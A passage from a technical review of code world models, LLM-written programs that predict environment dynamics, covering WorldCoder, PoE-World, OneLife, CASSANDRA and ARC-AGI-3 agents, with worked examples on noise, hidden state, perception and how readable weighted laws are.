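# Noise, hidden state and perception in world models written as code

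## What a code world model is and where plain programs fall short

A world model predicts what an environment will do next, given its past and the action an agent takes. A code world model is an ordinary program that makes this prediction. A large language model usually writes the program, then corrects it against records of what the environment did. The idea took its present form in 2024, and by 2026 coding agents were writing such programs for games whose rules they had not been given. The programs reproduce fixed rules exactly, but they have trouble with random events, facts the agent cannot observe, and raw images or text. Researchers have responded by either putting probabilities into the code or handing part of the prediction to a neural network. Both approaches change what a person can learn about the model by reading it, and readability was one reason for writing it as code.

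### Transition functions, rollouts and planners

The core of a world model is its transition function, which maps a state and an action to the next state. A state describes the situation at one moment; in a box-pushing puzzle, it lists the positions of the player, boxes and walls. If an action can have only one outcome, the function has the form s′ = f(s, a), where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. In general, it assigns a probability p(s′ | s, a) to each possible next state. A transition function and a reward for reaching good states together form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal model of an agent acting in a world it can see in full. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information about the past needed to predict what comes next.

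Repeatedly applying the function to its own predictions gives a rollout, a simulated future. A planner is a search procedure that compares rollouts and picks the first action of the best one. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, treats usable rollouts as a higher level of capability than one-step prediction. This ranking is reasonable because a model that gets single steps nearly right may be useless for planning twenty steps ahead. Each mistake becomes part of the input to the next prediction.

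A language model can make each prediction itself, by reading a description of the current state and producing a description of the next one. Or it can write the code that computes every transition, a role that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, describe as being the author of the world model. The simplest reason to write code is that calling a language model at every simulated step is very slow, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, points out.

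### Writing the program and repairing it

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes one of two systems from that year that established the basic approach. Its agent learns a Python transition function and a Python reward function from its own experience. The state is a set of objects, each with a name, a position and a few other fields. A door, for example, has one yes-or-no field for whether it is open and another for whether it is locked. The agent first acts at random for a while and stores every transition. GPT-4 then receives a random sample of these transitions and writes a candidate program, which is tested on all the stored transitions. Whenever a prediction differs from what was recorded, GPT-4 receives the failed case and is asked to debug the program.

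The cycle repeats until the program reproduces every recorded transition and reward exactly and is also optimistic. A program is optimistic if it predicts that some sequence of actions ends in a positive reward. Optimism matters when rewards are rare because it leads the agent to test a guess, such as that touching the key earns a reward. If the guess is wrong, the failed prediction provides the evidence for the next repair.

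On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the WorldCoder agent learned a working model after 50 actions and about $15 of language-model use. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data almost surely included Sokoban, which helped. But a language model prompted to play the game directly solved only about 15% of basic levels, and WorldCoder also learned a nonstandard variant with teleporters that switch off when a box blocks them.

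Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, started from a written description of the environment and, in most cases, ten recorded episodes. Their method, GIF-MCTS, searches a tree of programs. At each step the language model can add lines to a partial program, improve a whole program after seeing one wrong prediction, or fix code that crashes. Monte Carlo tree search chooses among these moves, trying branches more often if they have done well so far. A program's score is its accuracy on the recorded transitions, with the next state, the reward and the end-of-episode flag counting for a third each. Across 18 environments, GPT-4 Turbo's programs averaged 0.91 in those with discrete actions and 0.40 in those with continuous actions, which include simulated humanoids.

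A planner scored surprisingly poorly when its program was not perfectly accurate. Dainese and colleagues also tested a grid game called Read to Fight Monsters, using a scale where random play scores 0 and planning with the real game scores 1. The planner scored 1.00 with a program whose accuracy was 1.00, but only 0.31 with one whose accuracy was 0.71. The researchers had to keep the monsters still for this test because the monsters move at random in the original game, and GIF-MCTS, like WorldCoder, assumes a deterministic world that the agent observes in full.

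### How well code does when the rules are fixed

Within that assumption, the results are very good. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) built a toy "sprint" world, a software project with a backlog, technical debt and bugs, in which every step adds one bug for each four units of debt. They gave the written rules to a small language model with 7 billion parameters, and it wrote a transition program that matched the true world at every step of 20-step rollouts. When the same model predicted each next state directly from the rules, it made its first error after about 2.3 steps on average. The program also ran at roughly 15,000 steps per second, while direct prediction took three seconds per step.

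The figure of 2.3 comes from three rollouts in one world, and Schwoebel and colleagues call it unrepresentative; in another of their worlds, the first error came after about 11 steps. Their replication across three worlds is stronger evidence. Code completed all 24 rollouts without a mistake, and direct prediction completed none. A stronger predictor would narrow the gap, but even a small error rate adds up over many steps. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, a rollout of t steps has no errors with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. Li and colleagues cite language models trained as predictors that reach about 99% accuracy per step in structured text games. At that rate, about 18% of 20-step rollouts would still contain an error.

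An exact program can still be wrong. The acceptance test in this experiment checks that a program runs and respects declared constraints, such as a stock never falling below zero. When a weaker model with 3 billion parameters wrote the code, every program passed the test, but none was correct on all its branches. A wrong rule in code is wrong in the same way every time, which at least makes it easier to find.

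ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games launched in March 2026, is a harder test because the agent isn't given the rules. The agent sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out by playing what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing the game for the first time.

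Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, gave a coding agent a workspace for a Python model of the game. The agent writes the model, replays its past actions in it, compares the resulting frames with the recorded ones, simplifies the code and then plans. A helper program runs the plan in the model and the game side by side and stops at the first frame that differs. With GPT-5.5, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a similar loop for the same games that uses each disagreement between program and record as a counterexample for the next draft. By July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had built Schema, which also writes each game's mechanism as a program, tests it and plans inside it.

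It is less clear how much of this success comes from the program. In a follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared versions of the design. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, an agent with an executable model and an exact replay check completed all 183 public levels and scored about 99%. An agent that only had to keep its model as prose, though it could still run short pieces of Python, also completed every level, scored 96%, and used under a third of the resources. In the main study, which used older models, the requirement to maintain a program lowered the score in three of four settings when nothing else was added. The full design with replay scored highest in all four, though in one its lead was less than a point.

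Later models seem to write the rules down unprompted. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and tracking state in its own shorthand. On games outside the public set, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) puts its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100% with that kind of support. Smaller systems also write rules down. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that keep confirmed rules, discarded hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and reports a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card.

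Agents can now find the rules and write them down when the rules are fixed and the display is clean. The replay check depends on both conditions, since it makes sense only if the same moves always produce the same frames and a short program can draw each frame cell for cell.

### An action that sometimes slips

Suppose a robot's wheels sometimes slip, so the command "right" moves it one square with probability 0.9 and leaves it in place with probability 0.1. The best deterministic program predicts a move every time. It is right on 90% of steps and on 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of 20-step rollouts. Debugging cannot raise these figures because the errors come from random slips rather than a bug in the program.

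A repair loop of the 2024 kind treats every slip as a bug all the same. If the robot once slipped on square 4 and once moved off it, no function of square and action reproduces both records, and the loop runs until its budget is gone. Dainese and colleagues saw this coming: with randomness or hidden facts, they wrote, "there is no set result for a given input". Things get worse when states seldom repeat, for instance because the state includes a clock t. Then a program can fit the log perfectly by listing the accidents:

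```python
def step(x, t, action):
    if (x, t) in {(4, 7), (6, 15)}:   # two recorded slips
        return x
    return x + 1 if action == "right" else x - 1
```

When moves sometimes slip, requiring a program to match the log exactly rewards the worse model. Suppose the log holds 100 moves, ten of which are slips. A program that lists all ten slips as special cases scores 100, and a program that never predicts a slip scores 90. On new data the first program does worse, because in each listed situation it predicts a slip that will happen only one time in ten.

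The method's theoretical guarantee also fails under noise. Tang and colleagues prove that an agent with a perfect planner reaches its goal within D × (K + 1) actions. D is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between any two states, and K is the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the rest. The proof requires the true dynamics to be among the candidate programs, but no deterministic program can exactly model a robot that slips at random.

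The usual remedy is to have the program return probabilities and to score it by likelihood, the probability it assigns to the observed data. For a sequence of steps, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the single steps, and its logarithm is a sum, which is easier to work with. On the log with 90 moves and ten slips, a program that sets the slip rate at 10% has a log-likelihood of about −32.5, compared with −69.3 for a rate of 50% and −47.0 for a rate of 1%. The deterministic program assigns zero probability to a slip, so a single slip makes its likelihood zero, however well it predicted the other 99 steps.

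Scoring programs by likelihood does not by itself prevent memorising. A program that lists every slip in its log gives that log a probability of 1, the best possible score, but fails at the first unlisted slip in new data. A sound procedure therefore needs either held-out records or a penalty on programs that grow with the number of slips. Making randomness repeatable does not help either. Schwoebel and colleagues pass a seed through their random worlds so that a simulated rollout can be reproduced, which is useful in a simulator, but a real robot has no seed.

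### The same view with two different sequels

Suppose the robot's wheels never slip, but some corridors have a door that may be bolted on the far side. The robot pushes one closed door and it opens, then pushes an identical-looking door in another corridor and nothing happens. In a list of single transitions, this looks just like wheel slip. The difference appears over repeated attempts, because a slip doesn't affect the next attempt, while a bolted door will stay shut when the robot pushes it again. A model that randomly decides whether the door is bolted at every push can get the overall frequency right and still lead a planner to push the same door forever.

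The standard formal model for acting with such hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to state s′. The agent never receives the state itself. What it can maintain is a belief state b, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given everything it has seen and done. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

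b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Z

The sum over s applies the transition function to the old belief. The factor O raises the probability of states that made the observation likely and lowers the probability of the others, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Schwoebel and colleagues use a family of small POMDPs in which the program draws a hidden disease and the agent orders tests that reveal symptoms before committing to a diagnosis. Suppose 70% of patients have disease A and 30% have disease B, and fever occurs in 20% of A cases and 90% of B cases. Testing does not change the disease, so the sum leaves the belief unchanged. If the test finds a fever, the weights become 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for A and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for B. Dividing by their total, 0.41, gives B a probability of about 0.66, so B is now the more likely disease.

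In that world, somebody wrote the hidden variable into the program. A learner with only a log is worse off, because the log has no column for the hidden state. The learner has to guess what the hidden facts are, how common they are at the start, how they change and how they affect what is observed, and it can test only the combined effect of these guesses against the data. Plain code with a memory can handle some hidden facts. For example, if a switch stays where the agent left it after going out of view, the program can store its position. The difficulty begins when past observations and actions don't determine the hidden fact.

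### Pixels where the program needs objects

A transition program in the WorldCoder style takes objects with names and fields as input. A camera delivers millions of numbers, without a field such as `door.locked`. Raw text lacks these fields too. For example, a reply of "fine, whatever" doesn't specify whether the person agreed. Zeng and colleagues call the step from raw observation to objects and variables state grounding, and distinguish it from mechanism discovery, which is finding how that state changes under an action. In a game made of cells in 16 colours, an agent can often write the grounding as code too. But a mug looks different in photographs as the light and angle change, and nobody has a good short program for recognising one.

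Exact matching fails on photographs even if nothing in the scene moves, since two photographs of the same mug on the same table differ in thousands of pixels. Rodionov warns that even on clean grids, requiring identical frames may lead an agent to fit incidental visual details. Perception errors also affect the search for rules. If an object detector misses the key in one frame, the log shows a key that vanished and came back, and the language model is asked for a rule under which keys vanish. From the log alone, it is hard to tell whether the cause was chance, a hidden fact or a bad detector.

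Tang and colleagues listed noise and perception among the limitations of their work in 2024. They proposed probabilistic programs for noise, and for perception they proposed programs with neural parts, pretrained object detectors, or models that handle both images and text. The field has largely followed these suggestions. Schwoebel and colleagues instead restrict their claims to worlds whose state somebody can write down as named variables, and leave pixels to learned models.

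### What it means to be able to read the model

Tang and colleagues also gave auditing as a reason for using code, because programming languages are designed for people to read. Even in a readable language, how well a given model can be audited depends mostly on whether its reader can do three things. The reader should be able to trace a prediction through the lines that produced it, foresee what the model will predict in a situation nobody has run yet, and repair the model by finding the cause of an error and changing it without breaking the rest. A reader can do all three with a short deterministic program, and a patient reader can do them with WorldCoder's model of a household-robot environment, which is over 250 lines long.

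The two remedies for the limits of plain code affect these tasks very differently, and a single line is enough to see how. Here is the slipping robot in probabilistic code, followed by a version that leaves the odds to a neural network:

```python
moved = random() < 0.9
moved = random() < net(image)
```

When the code contains an explicit probability such as 0.9, the reader can trace the forecast to that number, predict the forecast for every square, and correct it by changing the number when the floor gets a new surface. Even a perfect model of that world would not explain why the robot slipped on a particular occasion. Probabilistic code gets harder to read as it gains more parts. PoE-World, for example, multiplies the predictions of many small programs, so no single program determines the final probability. In a POMDP, the reader may understand every line about doors and bolts and still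 need a computer to calculate the belief after thirty observations.

When a program calls a neural network, as in `net(image)`, a reader can see what goes into the network, what comes out and what the program does with the output. This call is the boundary between the code and the neural model. The reader can't follow the computation inside the network, so predicting its output requires running it, and fixing it requires retraining or replacing it.

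How much this matters depends on what is left outside the program. It may be one probability, a correction that a network adds to written equations, or nearly everything the agent sees. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state of a visual world in a persistent program, and a learned video model turns that state into pictures. A reader can learn from the program why a door is open, but not why the picture shows it half shut.

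## Weighted code laws for random events: PoE-World and OneLife

Writing one slip rate into a program is easy, but a video game has dozens of quantities to predict at every frame, and the learner isn't told which ones are random. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) rarely uses the language model to estimate probabilities. The model instead writes hundreds of small deterministic programs, and the system blurs each program's prediction, multiplies the blurred predictions together and fits a weight to each program. OneLife, from later that year, also multiplies predictions, but applies each program only to the situations and attributes it concerns. In both systems, a person can read any single program in a minute, but the probabilities depend heavily on the weights, which are outside the code.

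### From a small program to a forecast

Each small program is a law, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues call an expert. Here is a simplified version of one of their laws for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game in which the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key.

```python
def belt_law(objects, action):
    if action == "NOOP":                     # no button pressed
        for player in objects.of_type("player"):
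            if touches_any(player, objects.of_type("conveyor_belt")):
                player.velocity_x = -1
```

The law sets one attribute of one type of object. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found deterministic Python much more effective than probabilistic programs, presumably because language models have seen far more of it in training. PoE-World turns the law into a distribution that peaks at the value the law sets, here −1, and adds noise so that every other value keeps some probability. If the law's condition fails or the law doesn't set an attribute, all values are equally likely.

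The model's forecast is the product of these distributions, each raised to the power of its law's weight:

p(o′ | h) = (1 ÷ Z) × ∏ᵢ pᵢ(o′ | h)^θᵢ

Here o′ is the next observation, h is the history of all observations and actions so far, pᵢ is the distribution from law i, and θᵢ is its weight. Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. A law whose condition fails gives a uniform distribution, which multiplies every outcome by the same number. Z divides that number out, so the law has no effect on the forecast.

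Calculating Z over every possible scene would take far too long. PoE-World therefore treats the objects' attributes as independent given the history, and normalises each one separately. As a result, if two skulls always turned round together at a random moment, the model would wrongly predict some scenes in which only one had turned.

The slipping robot shows how a weight can give a deterministic law a probability. Suppose the law predicts that "right" always moves the robot, and the added noise changes this to 0.99 for moving and 0.01 for staying. At weight 1, the model predicts one slip per hundred steps on average. If the log holds 90 moves and 10 slips, the best fit has odds of 9 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. That requires 99^θ = 9, so the weight θ is about 0.48. The model now gives slips the correct probability, but their rate of 0.1 appears nowhere in its code. The rate can't be read from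 the weight alone either, because with noise of 0.001 the same log would give a weight of about 0.32.

### Proposing laws and weighing them

PoE-World starts from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, which is under a minute of play. Ten modules describe short stretches of it to GPT-4o in words, one type of object at a time. Each module covers a different kind of regularity, such as how objects move by themselves or what happens when they touch. One module prompts GPT-4o for four possible reasons for a single change. If the player's vertical velocity became −4 while the player was touching both a ladder and an unknown object, one answer may attribute the change to the ladder and another to the unknown object. A second prompt turns each reason into a program.

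Many of these laws are wrong, so PoE-World weights them. It chooses the weights that maximise the likelihood of the recorded play, Σₜ log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ), minus a penalty on large weights. If a later frame shows the player touching only the unknown object and not rising, the law that attributes the rise to that object loses weight. PoE-World fits the weights with L-BFGS, a gradient method suited to problems with little data and few parameters. It then deletes every law with a weight below 0.01 and repeats the process as the agent records more frames.

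In PoE-World, a bad law loses its weight while the rest of the code stays the same, whereas WorldCoder has to find and repair the faulty lines inside one program. PoE-World suggests that this is why its method can build much larger models.

In slides for the NeurIPS conference, Piriyakulkij and colleagues recommend likelihood scoring even when the game itself is deterministic. They argue that an exact-match score rewards only perfect predictions, and no program of manageable size predicts an Atari game perfectly. This is sensible for learning, but it changes what the probabilities mean. A forecast of 0.6 may mean either that the game is random at that point or that the laws only roughly describe a deterministic event.

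### The whole history instead of a hidden state

PoE-World handles facts the agent cannot see by conditioning its laws on the history. The usual alternative is a hidden state that summarises the past, as in a POMDP. The two formulations are mathematically equivalent, but Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose the history because it keeps the laws separate. Their example is a variable for how long the player has been falling. Adding it to a shared hidden state changes the input and output of every law, so the system has to revise them all together. If the laws read the history instead, one law can count the falling frames itself and the others stay the same.

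A law of this kind could also handle the bolted door by using the record to predict that a door which stayed shut at the last push will stay shut at the next. But the model would contain no variable for the bolt. If three laws depended on the bolt, its state would have to be inferred separately in each, and the current probability that the door is bolted would not be stored anywhere a reader could look it up. *PatchWorld* (2026), which describes a later system, makes this criticism of PoE-World and WorldCoder, arguing that both mainly produce local transition code, without a lasting belief about hidden facts that other code can consult.

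### Ruling out impossible scenes

Because the laws are approximate, the scenes their product predicts are approximate too. The Montezuma model, for example, uses a generic downward path instead of the exact physics of landing, which can leave the player a few pixels inside the floor. PoE-World therefore also learns hard constraints, which are programs that check a predicted scene and return yes or no.

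PoE-World ended up with four constraints for Montezuma's Revenge, all about contact. A player touching a platform or a conveyor belt must have its feet level with the top, and a player touching a rope or a ladder must have its body centred on it. The model multiplies a scene's probability by 1 if the scene satisfies at least one constraint and by 0 if it satisfies none.

PoE-World requires only that at least one constraint hold, which is a weak requirement. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose it because normal play can violate a constraint. For example, a player climbing down a ladder overlaps the platform attached to it. They expect that a model of the real world should require all its constraints to hold at once. PoE-World also ignores the constraints while fitting the weights, because a yes-or-no test provides no useful gradient. The weights are therefore fitted to a slightly different model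 from the one the planner uses.

With the constraints, the planner reached the key in 5 of 9 attempts, compared with 2 of 9 without them. In an altered version of the game, it reached the key in 4 attempts with the constraints and 2 without. Next-observation accuracy barely changed, rising from 0.30 to 0.31 in the original game and staying at 0.43 in the altered one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that the constraints limit the damage from bad predictions without making them correct, so that a long plan remains usable. That fits the results, but with so few attempts, a gap of 5 to 2 or more in the constraints' favour would turn up about one time in six even if they made no difference.

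### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, in their original forms and in altered ones. The altered Pong has three balls and three opponents. The altered Montezuma stacks three copies of the lower part of the first room and adds skulls to jump over. The agents received demonstrations only of the original games. These did not show good play, and the one for Montezuma never earned a reward. The agents could then take at most 3,000 steps of their own. WorldCoder had the same planner and the same $20 budget for language-model calls.

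PoE-World learned some Pong very quickly, but not enough to win. In games played to 21 points, its agent lost by 12.3 points on average, the WorldCoder agent by 17.0 and a random player by 20.7. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that works without a world model, lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million.

The result was clearer in Montezuma's Revenge, where PoE-World's agent picked up the key, worth 100 points, in both versions. No other method scored, including PPO after 20 million steps. PoE-World's score counts the best of three planning runs for each learned model, so its average is 100 points despite a success rate of 5 in 9.

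Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested prediction directly on 1,000 frames of random play. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time and WorldCoder 10%. PoE-World predicted 76% of the moving objects' individual attributes correctly and WorldCoder 58%. PoE-World's model ran to over 4,000 lines and WorldCoder's to under 100. WorldCoder's program let the player fly around the map and included bullets that the game doesn't have. On random frames of Pong, the methods did about equally well, because a random player seldom hits the ball and so these frames hardly test what a model has learned.

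Reaching the key takes at least 100 actions, and a model that gets 31% of frames right could not predict that far ahead exactly. The planner doesn't need exact predictions that far ahead, because it divides the route into short stages, each ending when the player touches an object, and it can make a new plan when the current one no longer leads to the goal.

The agent also never had to interpret the screen, because OCAtari, a tool that works out the positions of objects from the game's memory, supplied the list of objects. OCAtari was so unreliable that Piriyakulkij and colleagues patched it by hand for each game, adding objects it had missed and correcting outlines that didn't meet when two objects touched. They tested only two games because patching OCAtari for the full Atari collection wasn't feasible. The patches matter a lot to the results because PoE-World relies heavily on contact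 between objects, and a wrong outline can switch a law on or off.

An outside test was less favourable to PoE-World. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, held one action down for eight frames and checked whether each model predicted the player's final position to the pixel. Starting from random situations in Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World was right 5% of the time for the recorded action and 3% across all possible actions. Mind-Studio, a single deterministic program written with the help of a file describing the game's layout and rules, was right 16% and 12% of the time. In Alien, PoE-World did better than Mind-Studio, with 23% against 16% for the recorded action.

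This test covers eight frames instead of one and gives no credit for spreading probability sensibly across possible outcomes, so its 5% isn't comparable with the earlier 31%. PoE-World's own planner also didn't finish within the time limit, so Dong and colleagues used a language model as the planner. In their main comparison, it reached five of eight subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge with either system's predictions.

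### OneLife: laws with preconditions

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies weighted laws to Crafter, a survival game with many more kinds of event. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights zombies and skeletons that move partly at random. The paper's system, OneLife, learns from a single episode without goals or rewards. A language model plays that episode and is told to trigger as many of the world's rules as possible. The model survives for about 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for random play, but it often fails to work out how to make the advanced tools.

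A OneLife law has a precondition, which is a yes-or-no test on the current state and action, and an effect, which gives a distribution for the few attributes the law changes. In the law for mining stone, the precondition requires the action "do", a stone in front of the player and a pickaxe in the inventory. The effect adds one stone to the inventory and turns the mined square into grass. OneLife compares the states before and after each recorded step and, for every part that changed, prompts a language model for laws that each explain as little as possible. Unlike PoE-World, it doesn't need separate modules for different kinds of regularity.

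For an attribute x, such as a zombie's horizontal position, the forecast is

p(x = v | s, a) ∝ ∏ᵢ φᵢ(x = v | s, a)^θᵢ

where φᵢ is the distribution from law i. The product covers only the active laws, meaning those whose preconditions hold and whose effects set x. Fitting follows the same rule. If the player moves right while a zombie moves left, only the laws about player movement and zombie movement have their weights adjusted. A law about the inventory gets neither credit nor blame for that step.

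Khan and colleagues argue that PoE-World's forecasts become noisy because irrelevant laws still contribute uniform predictions. The formulas don't quite support this, because an exactly uniform factor cancels out of the forecast. It doesn't affect fitting either, since changing its weight doesn't change the likelihood. Leaving such laws out does save computation, and it means a law about zombies needs no distribution over map squares and inventory items.

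### What the Crafter-OO results measure

Khan and colleagues tested OneLife in Crafter-OO, a version of Crafter they built for the purpose. It exposes the full state of the game, including the whole map, the time until each zombie can attack again and even the state of the random-number generator. OneLife's law for regaining health, for example, reads an internal recovery counter. The results are therefore about learning random events and don't show how OneLife would cope with hidden state.

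Since the state of the random number generator is visible, a perfect program could predict every "random" move exactly. It would have to reproduce the order in which the game's creatures draw their random numbers, because updating two zombies in the opposite order would change the moves. Khan and colleagues would rather learn the kind of rule a person would want to read, such as that zombies wander and chase the player when near.

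The main test gives a model 7 to 11 candidates for the next state, only one of which is true. In a false state, a creature may have teleported, or the player may have made the wrong tool. The model should give the true state the highest probability. A second test samples a next state from the model and counts the edits needed to correct it.

| Method | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Edits needed |
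|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's fitting method | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

OneLife did best at ranking the true state above impossible ones, and it beat PoE-World's fitting method in 16 of 23 scenarios. But more than 80% of the time, it still gave some impossible state a higher probability than the true one. Its mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on, was 0.479. This implies that when the true state wasn't first, it was typically second or third.

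The comparison with PoE-World needs some care because its original modules work only on Atari, so Khan and colleagues had to reimplement its fitting method and supply it with OneLife's laws. The reimplementation scored 10.8%, which is within the 9% to 14% expected from random guessing among 7 to 11 candidates and below the score with no fitting. Something in the method clearly went wrong on this game, but the experiment replaced the whole method at once, so it doesn't show which part caused the problem. Fitted weights helped OneLife rank states but didn't reduce the number of edits.

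In a planning test, Khan and colleagues simulated two plans in each of three situations, and the learned model preferred the better plan every time. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight. In one situation, making a sword before fighting zombies doubled the damage per second in the real game, from 1.0 to 2.0. The model greatly underestimated this gain, predicting a rise from 1.67 to 2.03.

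### Reading a law without its weight

Suppose a law gives a zombie a 0.8 probability of moving towards the player, 0.1 of staying still and 0.1 of moving away. If the law is the only active one and has weight 1, the model uses these probabilities unchanged. At weight 0.5, the model takes their square roots, 0.894, 0.316 and 0.316, and divides each by their sum, which gives about 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. Someone who reads the law but not its weight would expect the zombie to stay still or move away one time in five, but the model predicts about two times in five. At weight 2, the probability of moving towards the player would be 0.97.

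The code can differ from the forecast even more than this. The zombie law that Khan and colleagues print contains no probabilities and simply moves the zombie one step towards the player, horizontally if possible. In their illustration of a learned forecast, a zombie has a 0.60 chance of moving up, 0.20 of moving left and 0.10 of staying put, with the rest divided between right and down.

Printing the weight beside each law would help, but it wouldn't be enough. Suppose the language model wrote the same zombie law twice, and fitting gave each copy a weight of 0.5. Together, the copies give the original forecast of 0.8, so the weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that the law is only half right. Deleting one copy as redundant would lower the forecast to 0.59.

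Two of OneLife's printed laws for skeletons show how laws can depend on each other. One predicts that skeletons stay where they are, and the other gives equal chances to staying and to moving one square either way along each axis. Both preconditions are always true, so the laws contradict each other at every step and the forecast depends on their weights. Suppose noise softens the first law to a probability of 0.98 for staying and 0.01 for each neighbouring position on the horizontal axis. The second law is uniform over these three positions, so it cancels out, and of the two weights, only the first law's affects how often the skeleton moves sideways. At a weight of 0.25, the chance of staying put on this axis falls from 98% to 61%.

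These examples have only one or two active laws. PoE-World's Montezuma model has over 4,000 lines in hundreds of laws, and a richer world could need thousands of laws. To predict a single attribute, a reader would have to check the condition of every law that might set it, then combine the distributions of those that apply. This is impractical by hand, even if each law is only a few clear lines.

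Tracing a forecast afterwards is much easier, because a product of laws splits neatly into parts. For two outcomes A and B,

log(p(A) ÷ p(B)) = Σᵢ θᵢ × log(pᵢ(A) ÷ pᵢ(B))

so a computer can list the active laws and show how much each one contributed. In the first zombie example, the law favours approaching over staying by 8 to 1, and at weight 0.5 it multiplies the odds by √8, or about 2.8. A reader can see from such a list which law to suspect when a forecast is wrong. Hard constraints don't fit into the sum, since they remove scenes outright, but a program can report which scenes they removed.

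A model's forecasts can be easier to anticipate if it predicts less. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) uses PoE-World's method to predict only which goals will hold after an agent has carried out a whole skill, such as reaching a platform. The fitting also starts with a bias towards little change, giving laws under which a skill leaves the other goals alone an expected weight of 0.5 and laws under which it changes them an expected weight of 0.001. A reader can then start by assuming that a skill affects its own goal and little else, and look for laws whose weights moved away from that default during fitting.

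Repairing a law is harder than editing its separate file. The edited law still has a weight that suited its old version, so the system has to fit the weights again. Refitting can also change the weights of unedited laws, which may apply in situations unrelated to the original mistake. For example, correcting a law about ladders could change how the model predicts a jump from a platform, even though the jumping code stays the same.

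## Code for fixed rules and neural networks for random variables: CASSANDRA

PoE-World and OneLife write random events as code, but the probabilities depend on weights outside the code. CASSANDRA, from the company Skyfall AI, uses code only for quantities that follow fixed rules and neural networks for the random ones. Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026) designed it for businesses, where most decisions affect both kinds of quantity. If a pizza shop buys a better oven, for example, the price and the shorter preparation time are certain, but the effects on customer satisfaction and sales are not.

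### Code first, then sampling

CASSANDRA divides the variables it observes into a deterministic group s and a stochastic group x. Its forecast for day t is

p(sₜ, xₜ | c) = p(sₜ | c) × p(xₜ | sₜ, c)

where c stands for yesterday's values of all the variables together with the action. This equation is true of any two groups of variables. The real assumption is in the first factor, which gives probability 1 to the values that a program computes and 0 to all others.

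The program has three kinds of function. A precondition function checks one requirement of an action, such as whether the park can afford a ride, and returns true or false with a short explanation. An action function computes an action's direct effects. A dynamics function computes what changes every day whatever the agent does, such as the date. In simplified form, one step of the whole model looks like this:

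```python
def next_day(old, action):
    new = old.copy()
    if all(check(old, action) for check in preconditions[action.name]):
        new.update(action_effects[action.name](old, action))
    new.update(daily_changes(new))
    for v in graph.order:                  # random variables, parents first
        same_day = [new[p] for p in graph.parents[v]]
        new[v] = network[v].sample(same_day, new.fixed, old, action)
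    return new
```

GPT-4.1-mini drafts the functions from the simulator's manual, without recorded data. CASSANDRA then runs them on 300 recorded transitions, half of them failed actions, and sorts the errors into four types: the code crashes, blocks an action that worked, allows an action that failed, or predicts wrong values. For each error, GPT-4.1-mini proposes three edits, each adding, removing or replacing a single function. CASSANDRA picks the edit that helps most on that transition and keeps it only if it also raises the average score on 300 validation transitions. This check makes the code less likely to fit chance details of individual transitions. Lymperopoulos and colleagues call the procedure an evolutionary algorithm.

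In the amusement-park simulator, these repairs raised accuracy from 85.9% to 94.5% in predicting whether an action would succeed. A version of WorldCoder adapted to learn from existing logs reached 90.5%. WALL-E, an earlier system that calls a language model to predict each next state, reached 87.8%.

### Why the random variables need a graph

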